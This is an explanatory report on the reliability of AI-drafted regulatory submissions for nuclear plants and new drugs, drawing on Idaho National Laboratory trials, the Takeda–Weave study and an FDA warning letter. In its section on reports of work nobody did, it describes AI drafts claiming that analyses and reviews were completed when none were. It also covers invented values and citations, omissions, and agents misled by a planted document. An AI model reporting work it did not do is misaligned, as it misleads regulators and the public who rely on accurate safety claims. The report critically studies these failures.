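# Reliability and Human Review of AI-Drafted Regulatory Submissions in Safety-Critical Industries

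## What is an AI-drafted regulatory submission?

A regulatory submission is one or more documents that an organisation sends to a regulator to obtain or keep permission for an activity or product. An electricity company files one before it runs a reactor at higher power, and a drug company files one before it first tests a new compound in people. Some organisations have begun to use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to write the first draft. People still correct the draft, fill its gaps and file it, but the model writes most of the sentences.

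The applicant is the organisation that files the submission, usually the designer, manufacturer or operator (US drug rules call it the sponsor). It signs the submission even if AI drafted it. The regulator is the public body that decides on the submission. In the United States, this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for commercial reactors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines. AI drafting adds an AI supplier, a firm that provides the drafting tool or the language model it runs on. The tool and the model often come from different firms. For example, the software company Weave built its drafting tool AutoIND on a model from OpenAI.

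In nuclear power, the central document is the safety analysis report, in which the applicant describes a facility and argues that it is safe. US rules, set out in the eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report*, require it to cover the facility, its design bases and the limits on its operation. The operator keeps the report up to date for as long as the plant runs. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, an Idaho National Laboratory study by Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), says that the report has roughly 18 chapters and that a typical chapter exceeds 100 pages.

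In early drug development, nonclinical summaries condense what laboratory and animal studies have shown about a compound. They form part of the investigational new drug application, which a US sponsor submits before human trials. Separate summaries, each based on study reports, cover pharmacology (what the drug does to the body), pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs, distributes and removes it) and toxicology. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, worked with two past applications from the drug company Takeda. One drew on 61 study reports totaling about 18,870 pages, and the other on 58 reports totaling about 11,425.

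In both industries the regulator reads a written account of work that other people did, so reviewers must be able to trace the account back to that work. *From Data to Evidence*, by Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, lists what this means for a reactor application. Each factual claim must have a source that a reviewer can find, each required topic must appear, and each value must be the same wherever it occurs. If one chapter gives a small research reactor's thermal power as 5 watts and another gives 5.5, the NRC will send a request for additional information, a formal question that the applicant has to answer before the review can finish.

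### From a flow meter to a licence

Thermal power, the rate at which the reactor core delivers heat to its coolant, is a good value to follow because much depends on it. A reactor's licence sets its maximum. In 2019, Southern Nuclear, the operator of the Joseph M. Farley plant in Alabama, asked to raise the limit for the plant's two units from 2,775 to 2,821 megawatts.

Operators calculate a reactor's thermal power from a heat balance. The accuracy of the result depends mostly on how accurately they can measure the flow of feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam. To allow for flow meter errors, NRC rules used to require that analyses of emergency cooling assume a reactor running at 1.02 times its licensed power. Since 2000, an operator with a better meter has been able to justify a smaller margin and apply to raise the reactor's licensed power by the difference.

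The new figure began in a laboratory. The meters came from a firm called Cameron, and Alden Research Laboratory calibrated them in a hydraulic duplicate of Farley's pipework. Cameron then combined the calibration results with the other sources of error and wrote engineering reports, which became the source documents for the request: the test reports, calculations and design records on which a submission rests. They put the total uncertainty in thermal power at 0.32 per cent for Unit 1 and 0.34 per cent for Unit 2. Southern Nuclear's *Submittal of License Amendment Request for Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate* (2019) applied the larger figure to both units:

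2,775 × (1 + 0.02 − 0.0034) = 2,821.07 megawatts

The company rounded this down to 2,821 megawatts. Adding 0.34 per cent gives just under 2,831 megawatts, the power at which the company ran its supporting analyses, so a reactor running at slightly higher power than its instruments showed would still be within the analysed range.

The number then went into the cover letter, the technical description and the marked-up licence pages, and the company's regulatory affairs director signed the request under penalty of perjury. NRC staff reviewed the calibration reports and uncertainty calculations, and Southern Nuclear sent five supplementary letters. Just over eleven months after the request, NRC's *Joseph M. Farley Nuclear Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2020) put 2,821 megawatts into paragraph 2.C(1) of both licences and into the technical specifications, the binding operating rules attached to them.

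A faulty value can pass through the same process. In January 2004 the NRC raised the limit for the Fort Calhoun plant from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts, based on a different ultrasonic flow meter. The operator then learned from Westinghouse that the meter might not be accurate enough. It had not yet used the extra power, and in May it asked for the old limit back, which the NRC granted within a week, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The problem was in the measurement, which the text had reported faithfully.

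### From an animal study to a first dose

In a drug application, the value to follow is the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005), a non-binding guidance for trials in healthy adults, defines it as the highest dose that does not produce a significant increase in adverse effects compared with the control group. An effect can count as adverse because it is biologically important, even if it is not statistically significant, so the NOAEL is partly a judgement. The guidance acknowledges that experts will often disagree about which effects are adverse.

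Toxicologists derive the NOAEL from observations on individual animals and state it in the study report. The sponsor uses the report to write the toxicology summary and to calculate the first human dose. For most drugs, the sponsor converts each species' NOAEL to a human equivalent dose by dividing it by a factor based on body surface area. The sponsor then selects the lowest of these doses, unless there is reason to think another species is a better guide to humans, and divides the selected dose by a safety factor, normally at least 10.

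Suppose the rat study converts to a human dose of 8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and the dog study to 5. The highest recommended starting dose is then 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Every step after the first is a division, so an error in the NOAEL that determines the dose carries through in proportion. If someone enters a dog NOAEL that is double the correct value, the dog's converted dose becomes 10, the rat's 8 becomes the lowest, and the starting dose rises to 0.8. The rat study limits the error here only because it happened to give a similar result.

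The eCFR rules for the application require an integrated summary of the drug's toxic effects. They also require a full tabulation of the data from each toxicology study that mainly supports the trial's safety. FDA expects that tabulation to list individual data points for each animal, which lets a reviewer check the summary against the data.

Farley could not lawfully run at the higher power until the NRC approved it. A drug trial, by contrast, may begin thirty days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend the trial. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk to volunteers, and an application with too little information to assess the risk.

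### How a language model writes a draft

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the passage is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model, which the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text.

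If a draft ends with "The rated thermal power of the unit is", the model will almost certainly continue with a number and a unit of power, because sentences of that kind do. Whether the number belongs to the right reactor depends on what the model learned in training and on the rest of the text it is continuing. Farley's documents are public and may have been in the training data, but a new drug's toxicology reports are normally confidential, so the model will not have access to them unless the applicant supplies them.

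Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way to supply them. Software finds relevant source passages and gives them to the language model to write from. In the form that Mapes and colleagues used for nuclear documents, it goes roughly like this:

1. Software divides the source documents into short passages.
2. An embedding model, a separate and usually smaller model, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores them.
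3. The writer asks for something, say a description of the control rod drive mechanisms, and the embedding model turns the request into a vector as well.
4. Software compares the request with every stored passage. The common measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common.
5. The best-matching passages go to the language model together with the request, and the model writes its text.

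Searching by meaning can match a query about "primary coolant pressure" to a passage on "reactor coolant system operating conditions", an example from Mandelli and colleagues. It is less reliable for exact identifiers such as regulation numbers, so their system also runs a keyword search and merges the two rankings, giving more weight to the keyword results.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool for permitting documents. The user sets the length of the passages, how far they overlap, how many the software may retrieve and how close a match must be. The user also supplies an outline and instructions for each section. One copy of a language model coordinates, while others research, write and review. AutoIND has a simpler setup. As Eser and colleagues describe it, software extracts the text of the study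 reports, sorts it by section of the application and places it in prompts that follow Takeda's style guide.

The model still writes one token at a time in all of these systems. Retrieval changes the text it continues from, which makes it far easier for the model to produce the right number, but it can still write something else. Retrieval also doesn't check whether the source is correct, so a tool that drafted Fort Calhoun's request from the meter's documentation would have repeated the meter's stated accuracy.

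### Drafting, evidence and product

This kind of drafting describes evidence that already exists. Cameron's uncertainty reports and Takeda's animal studies were finished before a model summarised them, so a reviewer with enough time could compare every sentence with its source.

AI can also help produce the evidence. *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads engineering documents and prepares input files for SAM, a program that simulates how heat and coolant move through an advanced reactor. *Generative AI Agentic Architecture for Nuclear Safety Analysis* (Yadav) describes work at Idaho National Laboratory on using generative AI for the safety analyses themselves. A mistake at this stage ends up in a source document, so the submission may quote that document accurately and still be wrong. Comparing the two will not reveal the mistake.

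AI built into the product or plant that needs approval, such as a neural network that helps to control a reactor or land an aircraft, is another separate case because the regulator has to judge how the AI behaves in service. AI that only drafts the submission has no role once the document is final, and nothing in the plant or the medicine depends on the model running correctly.

Drafting can be hard to separate from producing evidence in an actual product. The nuclear AI supplier Everstar sells a drafting tool, Gordian, that comes with physics and engineering tools. Nuclear Engineering International says these make its output "computed and verified, not inferred". If such a tool calculates a value that no source document contains and puts it in the draft, it has produced evidence, and that value needs the same checks as an engineer's calculation.

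### Who drafts this way in 2026, and why

Nuclear power has the most visible activity, much of it in and around US national laboratories. In February 2026 Sinha Roy and colleagues reported using the Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a real test facility in Idaho. In March the Department of Energy (2026) announced a larger demonstration, in which Gordian converted safety documents written for the department's own authorisation process into a chapter of an NRC licence application. The 208-page chapter took about a day, while the department says a team would typically need four to six weeks (Nuclear News, *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026). The department intends to have AI write first drafts and its experts spend their time refining and reviewing them instead. Of the other laboratory projects under way,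 the closest to a real filing is by Mandelli and colleagues, who used AI to draft 53 sections of a safety analysis report that Idaho State University is preparing for its AGN-201M research reactor.

For medicines, the best-documented case is the Takeda study. AutoIND produced complete first drafts of the nonclinical summaries in 3.7 hours for one application and 2.6 for the other. Eser and colleagues compare this with about 100 hours by hand, which is an estimate from experienced writers. The FDA had already cleared the human-written versions of both applications, and the AI drafts were never submitted. Aviation companies also have to prove safety in long documents, but there is much less public evidence of how much they use AI to draft them.

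The published record on AI-drafted submissions consists mainly of trials. Actual use may well be more extensive, because companies have little reason to announce how they wrote a particular submission.

The Farley request shows why AI drafting is attractive. Mapes and colleagues point out that the change to the plant's technical specifications was fewer than 20 words, while a request of this type often exceeds 150 pages. Its writers had to draw on about 10,000 pages of plant and regulatory documents, more than any one person can know well. Specialists who can do this are scarce and expensive. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026), which looked at AI for the safety reports needed to move small reactors by road or rail, cites limits on both funding and staff.

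Deadlines add to the pressure. Drug companies often wait for the last toxicology results and then have to add them quickly to a nearly finished application. In nuclear power, a US executive order of May 2025 set a goal of 5 gigawatts of additional output from existing reactors by 2030, and each increase needs a licence amendment. But the time savings in the trials apply only to the first draft, which an applicant still has to review and correct before filing. The experts who reviewed the Microsoft tool's chapter expected the tool to cut the total effort by about half, much less than the drafting times alone suggest.

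## What errors do AI drafts contain, and how often?

Researchers have described the errors in AI drafts in some detail but have rarely counted them. Most of the nuclear examples come from Idaho National Laboratory, and the best medicines examples come from the Takeda trial. Some errors are false statements. Others, which a reader can miss more easily, are true statements in the wrong place or omissions of required content.

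### Five failures from one sentence

In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) tried to get a retrieval system to reproduce the facts in one sentence from Farley's request. The sentence is about the containment, the reinforced building around a reactor that must hold in steam and radioactive material after an accident. According to the sentence, water sprays keep the pressure in the building below its design pressure if a coolant pipe or a main steam line breaks. The design pressure is 54 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure).

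The system could search 6,662 pages of Farley's technical specifications, its safety analysis report and generic documents for plants of its type. The researchers left the request itself out of this collection. Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model that a laboratory can run on its own computers, wrote the answers. Its instructions were to answer "I don't know" when unsure and not to invent information.

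When the researchers asked for the design pressure of Farley's containment, the system answered 55 psig, but Farley's safety analysis report gives 54. The system had retrieved a generic document that prints 55 in square brackets, apparently as a placeholder for each plant's own value. This kind of error, wrong retrieval, can pass a casual check because the answer matches the retrieved passage. A reviewer would have to notice that the passage came from the wrong document.

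The model misread a passage when the researchers typed a search phrase instead of a question. The search found the right page and the model gave the right pressure, but it added that the value came from table 6.2-6, which does not contain it. The wording of the source sentence partly explains the error. It mentions both the highest pressure in an accident and the design pressure before citing the table, so a reader could think the table shows either figure. The researchers first blamed the model, but in their longer report two months later, Mapes and colleagues blamed the plant's document instead.

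The system also used knowledge from outside the source documents. When the researchers asked whether the sprays keep the pressure below the design value, the search returned irrelevant text. The model still answered yes and correctly described how spray condenses steam, which it must have learned in training. The answer is true, but in a draft it would be an unsupported statement because nothing the search found backs it. The lack of support matters little for the physics of steam, but it matters more when the model fills in a value that differs from plant to plant.

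AI drafts can contain invented information, usually called hallucination. In one case, a model expanded MSLB, which nuclear engineers use for "main steam line break", as "Minor Stationary Leak", although it correctly answered whether the sprays raise or lower the pressure. Models also fabricate citations, and such citations have appeared in published official documents.

Finally, the researchers asked the model directly what MSLB means, and it refused to answer. The search had again returned irrelevant text, although the abbreviation is on page 6.2-31 of the safety analysis report and an ordinary text search would have found it. A refusal wastes the writer's time but adds nothing false to the draft. However, the same model, with the same instructions and documents, had invented a meaning for MSLB when the term was incidental to the question. A tool that refuses to answer one question when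 it lacks information may therefore still invent information when answering another.

In three of the five cases (the wrong pressure, the answer from outside knowledge and the refusal), the failure began when a search returned the wrong text. The researchers picked the examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how often each one happens.

### Reports of work that nobody did

Writing a whole section is harder than answering a question. For their longer report, Mapes and colleagues used AiVA, an Idaho system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to draft Farley's section on control rod drive mechanisms, which move the rods that control the reaction. They gave AiVA the matching sections from other plants' requests as examples. A nuclear licensing expert judged the wording mostly acceptable and thought the draft covered all the main points.

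The draft also stated that updated earthquake and accident loads were within the allowable limits, but no one had calculated updated loads. The examples probably caused this error. Applicants file after they finish their analyses, so every past request reports finished analyses, and a model that continues the pattern will report them whether or not they exist. The real request depended on specialist programs such as VIPRE-01, which the model could not run.

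The draft's numbers were wrong in a similar way. It gave 554.2°F for the temperature of the coolant returning to the reactor, but Farley's value is 541.1°F. Much of the text came from the request for the Byron and Braidwood plants, where the corresponding temperature is 555.1°F. Other figures are also close to those in that request but don't match them, such as a design temperature of 645°F instead of 650°F. The model seems to have learned what kind of number appears in each place.

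The researchers then added ten pages retrieved from Farley's own documents. The new draft still had the wrong temperature, 553.8°F, and cited a 1974 edition of the engineering code that governs the equipment instead of the 1968 edition. It also included the false statement that existing design conditions "have been reviewed for impact". A smaller model, which the team had trained further on the NRC's public documents, copied the Catawba plant's section almost word for word, added a note naming Catawba as its source, and then produced pages of irrelevant text.

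Claiming a review or analysis that never happened is a worse problem for the applicant than giving a pressure as 55 psig instead of 54. A reviewer can look up the correct pressure in the source documents, but can catch the false claim only by asking for the analysis or already knowing that it doesn't exist.

The same report also gives scores, which are closer to an error rate. The team used one language model to turn Farley's request into 450 questions and another to mark the answers from 0 to 100, with partial credit, so an average score is not the percentage of answers that were right. AiVA averaged 58.7 without any retrieved documents, and 52.7 or 46.3 with them, depending on the search method. Retrieval helped a much smaller model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, which rose from 32.9 to as much as 43.9. AiVA may have scored lower with retrieval because it had already learned something about Farley from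 public documents and poorly chosen passages interfered. A model has no such knowledge of a confidential toxicology report, so the result is weak evidence about whether retrieval helps a drug company.

### What a draft leaves out or buries

An omission is required content that is missing from a draft. Safety analysts who read the reactor chapter by Sinha Roy and colleagues found few numerical parameters in it. For example, the chapter lacked the shutdown margin, which measures how far below a self-sustaining chain reaction the control rods can bring the reactor. The source documents also lacked that value, because the reactor was hypothetical and its design unfinished. Other parameters were in tables and figures in the source documents, but the tool's embedding model could process only text.

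These two omissions look identical on the page but need different remedies. In the first case an engineer has to produce a value, and in the second someone has to give the tool a table in a form it can read. A gap marker, a label the drafting tool inserts where it found no evidence for a required topic, at least shows the reviewer where to look. In one test of the retrieval settings, the Microsoft tool wrote that certain dimensions were still to be confirmed from a named engineering report. The team counted this as a loss of quality, which is fair for a finished document, but in a first draft such a note is much safer than a plausible but unsupported dimension.

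Misplaced emphasis is harder to identify because every sentence in the passage may be true. In the Takeda drafts, long descriptions of experimental methods drew attention away from the findings, and vague phrases such as "at higher doses" appeared where readers needed the specific dose. Toxicology reports consist largely of methods, so a summary that gives methods the same share of space will obscure the results. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing*, a study of journal manuscripts, lists two related errors: distorted framing of a risk and omission of clinically important patient subgroups.

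A draft can also confuse a safety limit with an operating range. The US Department of Energy told Nuclear News that Everstar's tool Gordian needed refinement in telling the two apart. The department gave no example, but suppose a reactor's coolant normally leaves the core at 700 to 750°C and its safety limit is 850°C. A draft that gives the normal range as 700 to 850°C removes the 100-degree margin from the safety argument. Both numbers appear in the source documents with the right unit, so a check that only matches numbers would pass them.

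Limits and ranges are easy to confuse because they describe the same quantity in nearly the same words. Graphs add to the difficulty. Mapes and colleagues showed a small Microsoft vision model a chart of acceptable operating conditions, with a separate boundary for each coolant pressure. The model described everything below the line for 2,400 pounds per square inch as acceptable, but the correct boundary depends on the pressure at the time.

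### The Takeda and Weave study

The most complete published assessment of AI drafts in medicines, by Eser and colleagues, covers AutoIND's drafts for the two past Takeda applications already described. An experienced regulatory writer and an engineer first tuned the tool's instructions on five reports from each application. Eser and colleagues left those ten reports out of the quality assessment, which is good practice because the tool would have had an advantage on them.

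One regulatory writer with at least six years' experience scored the drafts in seven categories, including correctness, completeness and emphasis. Each category had several criteria, each marked from 0 (not present) to 3 (fully compliant with regulatory expectations). The percentages are the marks awarded as a share of the maximum.

| Score (per cent) | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
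| Overall | 69.58 | 77.85 |
| Correctness, every section | above 89 | above 89 |
| Completeness, pharmacokinetics | 61 | 76 |
| Completeness, toxicology | 32 | 59 |
| Emphasis, toxicology | 6.7 | 37 |

A draft that earned a 2 ("acceptable") on every criterion would score 66.7 per cent, so the first application was only slightly better than acceptable overall. An emphasis score of 6.7 per cent is an average of 0.2 marks out of 3, so the writer must have given most of those criteria a zero. Toxicology also scored lowest on completeness, and the sponsor derives the first human dose from that section.

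Correctness was much better, but 89 per cent is not the share of sentences that were true, which the study does not report. The study describes several mistakes. The draft gave 11 hours for the onset of an effect that began at 7 hours, and it reported an increase in a measurement where the source reported a decrease. It described a relationship between dose and response where the data showed none. It also assigned no-observed-adverse-effect levels to in-vitro studies, which makes no sense because those studies expose cells or tissue in a dish, not animals.

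The drafts were three to five times as long as experts' versions, yet 35 per cent of the summaries lacked essential elements of study design, such as the number of animals in each group. The overall scores measure quality rather than the share of text that needs revision, so they don't support the conclusion Eser and colleagues draw from them, that 10 to 25 per cent of the content needed revision. The researchers also estimate that the text needed cutting in 70 to 80 per cent of cases and reordering in 60 to 70 per cent.

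The time saving is also uncertain, because the 100 hours for a human draft was only an estimate. The paper also reports that output rose from 0.2 to 12.1 pages an hour, but some of the extra output is padding that an editor would have to remove.

Eser and colleagues report that the drafts contained no critical regulatory errors, but their results include both of the examples they gave of such an error. They defined a critical error in advance as a misrepresentation or omission likely to change how a regulator interprets a drug's safety, effectiveness or compliance. Their examples were a wrongly attributed no observed adverse effect level and the omission of a mandatory dose-formulation analysis. They report that the model assigned these levels to studies that cannot have them, and that the drafts omitted the analysis every time the rules required it.

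Dose-formulation analysis is a laboratory check that the mixture given to the animals contained the intended amount of drug. If the mixture was at half strength, the animals received half the stated dose, and the recorded safe level is twice what it should be. That error can carry through to the first dose in people. If the summary omits the analysis, a regulator has to look in the full study report to rule out such an error.

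The finding of no critical errors is better read as the assessors' judgment than as a count of zero. The definition covers errors "likely to alter" a regulator's interpretation, and it explicitly includes the missing analysis. The assessors may have reasoned that the FDA would find that analysis in the study reports, and an adverse effect level for a dish of cells may be too obviously wrong to mislead a toxicologist. The expert panel also said that no single error would necessarily have prevented an application from being accepted. But the paper does not use any of these points to explain why either error was not critical.

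If an omission occurs in every draft, a single fix can prevent it in all future drafts. Eser and colleagues make this point about most of the faults they found and suggest templates with mandatory fields. They did not test whether the templates worked.

The study used an October 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo, which is now more than two years old. Both applications came from one company and concerned the same broad type of drug. The authors worked for Weave, which sells the tool, or for Takeda, which used it, and the two companies paid for the study. They therefore had an interest in a good result, although they published many unflattering details.

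### Two nuclear drafts and their judges

The Department of Energy reports that one expert evaluated Gordian's 208-page chapter for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. According to a department spokesperson, the expert found it comparable to a Revision 0 document, an organisation's first version before rounds of correction. The department has not published how many errors the expert found or how long the review took. It was still developing a scoring method for the tool when it announced the result in March 2026.

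The task was also easier than writing a safety analysis from engineering calculations, because Gordian started from safety documents that experts had already written. The department attributed gaps in the chapter to gaps in those documents, which were preliminary, and praised the tool for flagging missing and inconsistent information. This explanation is plausible, but without a list of what the documents lacked, an outsider cannot tell how many gaps the tool found in them and how many it introduced.

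Sinha Roy and colleagues disclosed more about their chapter, including complaints from the nuclear safety analysts at the laboratory who reviewed it. The chapter gave the reactor a thermal power of 600 megawatts, typical of large gas-cooled designs, although the test facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. It also described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other kinds of reactor. These errors appear to come from knowledge outside the tool's source documents. When the team set the tool to accept loosely matching passages, it produced more of this generic but plausible material.

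Software faults caused other errors. The tool limited how long its copies of the language model could discuss a section, and when it cut them off, parts of their conversation ended up in the chapter, where reviewers found leftover instructions and first-person sentences. These errors are embarrassing but readers will notice them, whereas a wrong leak rate is more dangerous because it looks normal. In a section that the team examined separately, the draft gave the containment's leakage limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second. The limit in the design document is 5,500, and no source contained the higher figure.

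The analysts expected a saving of about half, but nobody measured it. Their estimate covers the whole document, including hazard and accident analyses, but they had seen only one chapter, a general description of the plant. The method may equally work better than the trial suggests, because the project team were not safety specialists, they wrote the instructions without the analysts' help, and the tool's feature for checking a whole document was not working.

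The same figure appeared before the trial in a 2025 white paper from NRIC, the National Reactor Innovation Center at the Idaho laboratory. The paper proposed the case study and projected that AI could cut both writing time and regulatory review by as much as 50 per cent. The Department of Energy has since cited that projection as the finding of a recent study. The later trial supports the projection for writing time with expert opinion, but it provides no evidence about regulatory review because no regulator reviewed the chapter.

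### Do newer models make fewer errors?

Findings about errors in AI drafts go out of date quickly. In 2023 Pfizer held a contest in which six technology companies used GPT-3.5 and smaller models to summarise safety tables from clinical trials. Landman, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models for safety-related table summarization in clinical study reports*, found that the entries varied most in factual accuracy. When one company trained a model further on past reports, the model's text scored better on automatic measures but contained false statements. The models are long out of date, but the same problem still applies to any test that scores drafts by their resemblance to old ones.

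In February 2025, Mapes and colleagues asked several stronger OpenAI models for the containment design pressure at six sites or units, covering 11 reactors. o1-pro and o3-mini-high each got two of the six right. With "deep research", a mode in which the model searches for documents and works on a question for about eight minutes, o1-pro got four right and o3-mini-high got all six. But when the team added "in psig" to the question about the Braidwood plant, o3-mini-high with deep research got it wrong. Six questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but the Braidwood result shows that a model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong after a small change in wording.

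In the reactor case study, Sinha Roy and colleagues gave the same instructions for one section to the Microsoft tool, which ran on GPT-4o from 2024, and to two newer chatbots. They scored each draft from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
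| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Both newer models got the leakage limit right. GPT-5.2 earned full marks for factual correctness, but its completeness score was no better than the older model's. It left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency.

Claude received perfect scores, but one passage that scored 5 contains an inconsistency. The evaluators quote the passage, a description of the protection system, as an example of good detail. It describes voting logic in which two out of four channels must agree, but lists only three channels, A, B and C. The design document may contain the same mismatch, or the "four" may be a provisional value, since it is in braces. Either way, this sort of inconsistency would prompt a question from the NRC.

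This test covered one section of one chapter, and neither chatbot model is the latest version. Still, the direction of the results is clear enough that the error rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo should not be used as estimates for current models.

Better models will not necessarily help when the source is wrong. The evidence here comes from hospitals. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested AI agents on 774 tasks in which one document contained misleading information. The agents made a serious error, such as naming the wrong side of the body, in 162 tasks (21 per cent), a figure that pools runs with different automated safeguards. Of 268 seriously wrong written statements, 156 cited the misleading document. As with the 55 psig at Farley, a reviewer who followed the citation would have found support for the error.

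### How often do people make the same errors?

Human writers also mix up units, contradict themselves and leave things out. The mistaken sentence about table 6.2-6 was in Farley's safety analysis report long before a language model repeated it. To judge whether AI makes submissions less reliable, a researcher would need to know how many errors human drafts contain, but there is very little published data on that.

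The closest thing to an error count comes from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers must report trial results. Dobbins, Cox and colleagues, in *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*, examined 358 first-time entries from four weeks in 2015, years before modern language models could have drafted them. Registry staff found major issues in 240 of them (67 per cent). In a closer look at 215 entries, 40 per cent had an invalid or inconsistent unit of measurement, and 24 per cent had internal contradictions. Industry entries had an average of 1.9 kinds of major issue, compared with 2.5 for other entries.

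Human work sent to an official body can contain many errors, but these figures are not a baseline for a toxicology summary or a safety analysis report. A registry entry is mostly a form with numbers in it. Staff also count an unclear description as a major issue, so an entry can fail without containing anything false.

Direct comparisons between AI and human drafts are scarce. Merck reports that its AI platform halved errors in first drafts of clinical study reports, the full accounts of individual trials. The error categories include data, citations and typographical errors. Merck also reports that the average time to produce a human-reviewed first draft fell from 180 hours to 80. Among these examples, this is the only published claim that AI reduces errors in regulatory documents. It is encouraging, but Merck's announcement gives the reduction only as a percentage. If the human drafts had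 many misspellings and few wrong numbers, the total could halve while serious errors stayed the same or increased.

An outside firm, Resaro, has tested a Merck drafting tool for clinical study reports. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) describes the test, in which hallucinations included omissions of critical information as well as invented details. The testers could not get the original trial documents, so they reconstructed the source material from the finished report. They could therefore check whether the report's text agreed with its tables, but not whether the tool had left out a table or whether a value was already wrong when it entered the report. The test covered one report, and the published account gives no error rate.

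Hospitals again offer a closer comparison. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, experts scored AI-generated and physician-written reports for the same patients. The AI reports scored higher on most dimensions, especially those that required combining and organising information, but lower on allergies and intolerances. The experts knew which reports were AI-generated, and the study took place at a single hospital. Still, the result suggests that average scores can mislead, since the AI did worse on the item where an error could most directly harm a patient.

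Error rates in AI drafts are hard to establish partly because regulatory writing has no agreed measure of quality. ACRP's *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI* (2026), an article from a professional body for clinical research, proposes post-edit distance, which measures how much people change a draft before they accept it. This would be easy to record and would show how much work a draft leaves for its editors. But it has a serious weakness as a measure of errors because it misses any error the editor doesn't notice, so a bad draft would score well if it were edited carelessly.

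Review by colleagues does not guarantee that a human-written document is correct. *Missed Opportunities in the Review and Revision of Clinical Study Reports* (Bernhardt and Cuppan, 2012) reports two cases at a large drug company and found no demonstrable improvement in quality from review. Researchers who mark an AI draft against the human version may therefore count a correct statement as an error because the human version is wrong.

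Without a baseline, the evidence cannot show whether AI drafts contain more or fewer errors than human ones. Thirty-five per cent of the Takeda summaries lacked essential design elements, but nobody knows the corresponding figure for human writers' first drafts. Merck's 50 per cent figure is a comparison between two quantities, neither of which is given. An AI first draft also should not be compared with a filed submission, which several people have already corrected.

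A fair test would give human writers and a current model the same source documents and have assessors mark both sets of drafts without knowing which was which. The assessors would count errors by type and seriousness and record how long each draft took to correct. Eser and colleagues had much of what they needed to run part of this test. Takeda held the FDA-cleared versions of the human-written summaries for both applications, and the writer who scored the AI drafts could have scored these on the same criteria, but Eser and colleagues report scores only for the AI drafts.

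## How have AI errors reached official documents?

The errors described so far come mostly from trials in which researchers looked for mistakes in unfiled drafts. In several other cases, a company or government used a faulty document before anyone noticed the problem. None of these documents was a submission from a nuclear, medicines or aviation applicant. The closest is a set of manufacturing records at a small US drug company.

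### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drug products in Livonia, Michigan, including one for shingles and another for genital herpes. US inspectors spent three days at the plant in October 2025, and the FDA issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April. The firm had told the inspectors that it used AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks, to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which tell staff how to make each batch. These were internal documents kept at the plant, not a regulatory submission.

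The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields products that meet their specifications. The firm replied that it had not known validation was legally required because its AI agent's output had never included the requirement.

If that account is right, the error was an omission that was especially hard to notice. The analysts who read the Idaho reactor chapter noticed that the shutdown margin was missing because they knew such a chapter should have one. Apparently nobody at Purolea knew enough to notice that process validation was missing. A gap marker might not have helped, since a tool can only mark a gap in a topic that somebody has told it to cover. But the account comes from the firm, which had a reason to blame the software. The letter does not describe what the firm asked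 the agent, so an outsider can't tell whether the model answered a question about legal requirements badly or never received one.

Purolea's quality unit, which must approve or reject such documents, should have checked the AI-written records, and the FDA treated the failure to review them as a violation in its own right. The FDA's letter does not quote any false sentences from the records, but Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, called the material "completely inaccurate" in an interview with Eglovitch (2026) for *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. Her main point, that the agency objected to the missing review and not to the use of AI for drafting, fits the letter better. If Purolea uses AI again, the letter requires an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear whatever the agent produces.

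AI accounts for only a small part of what was wrong at the plant. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes and relied on its suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. The agency also considers its shingles and herpes products unapproved new drugs. A company run like this would probably have had poor procedures even without AI, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of AI drafting at a competent manufacturer.

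Purolea stopped production. Some of its unexpired products were still on sale, and the FDA asked how the firm would verify that they met specifications. In its letter, the FDA imposed no fine but warned of seizure or an injunction if the firm did not correct the violations.

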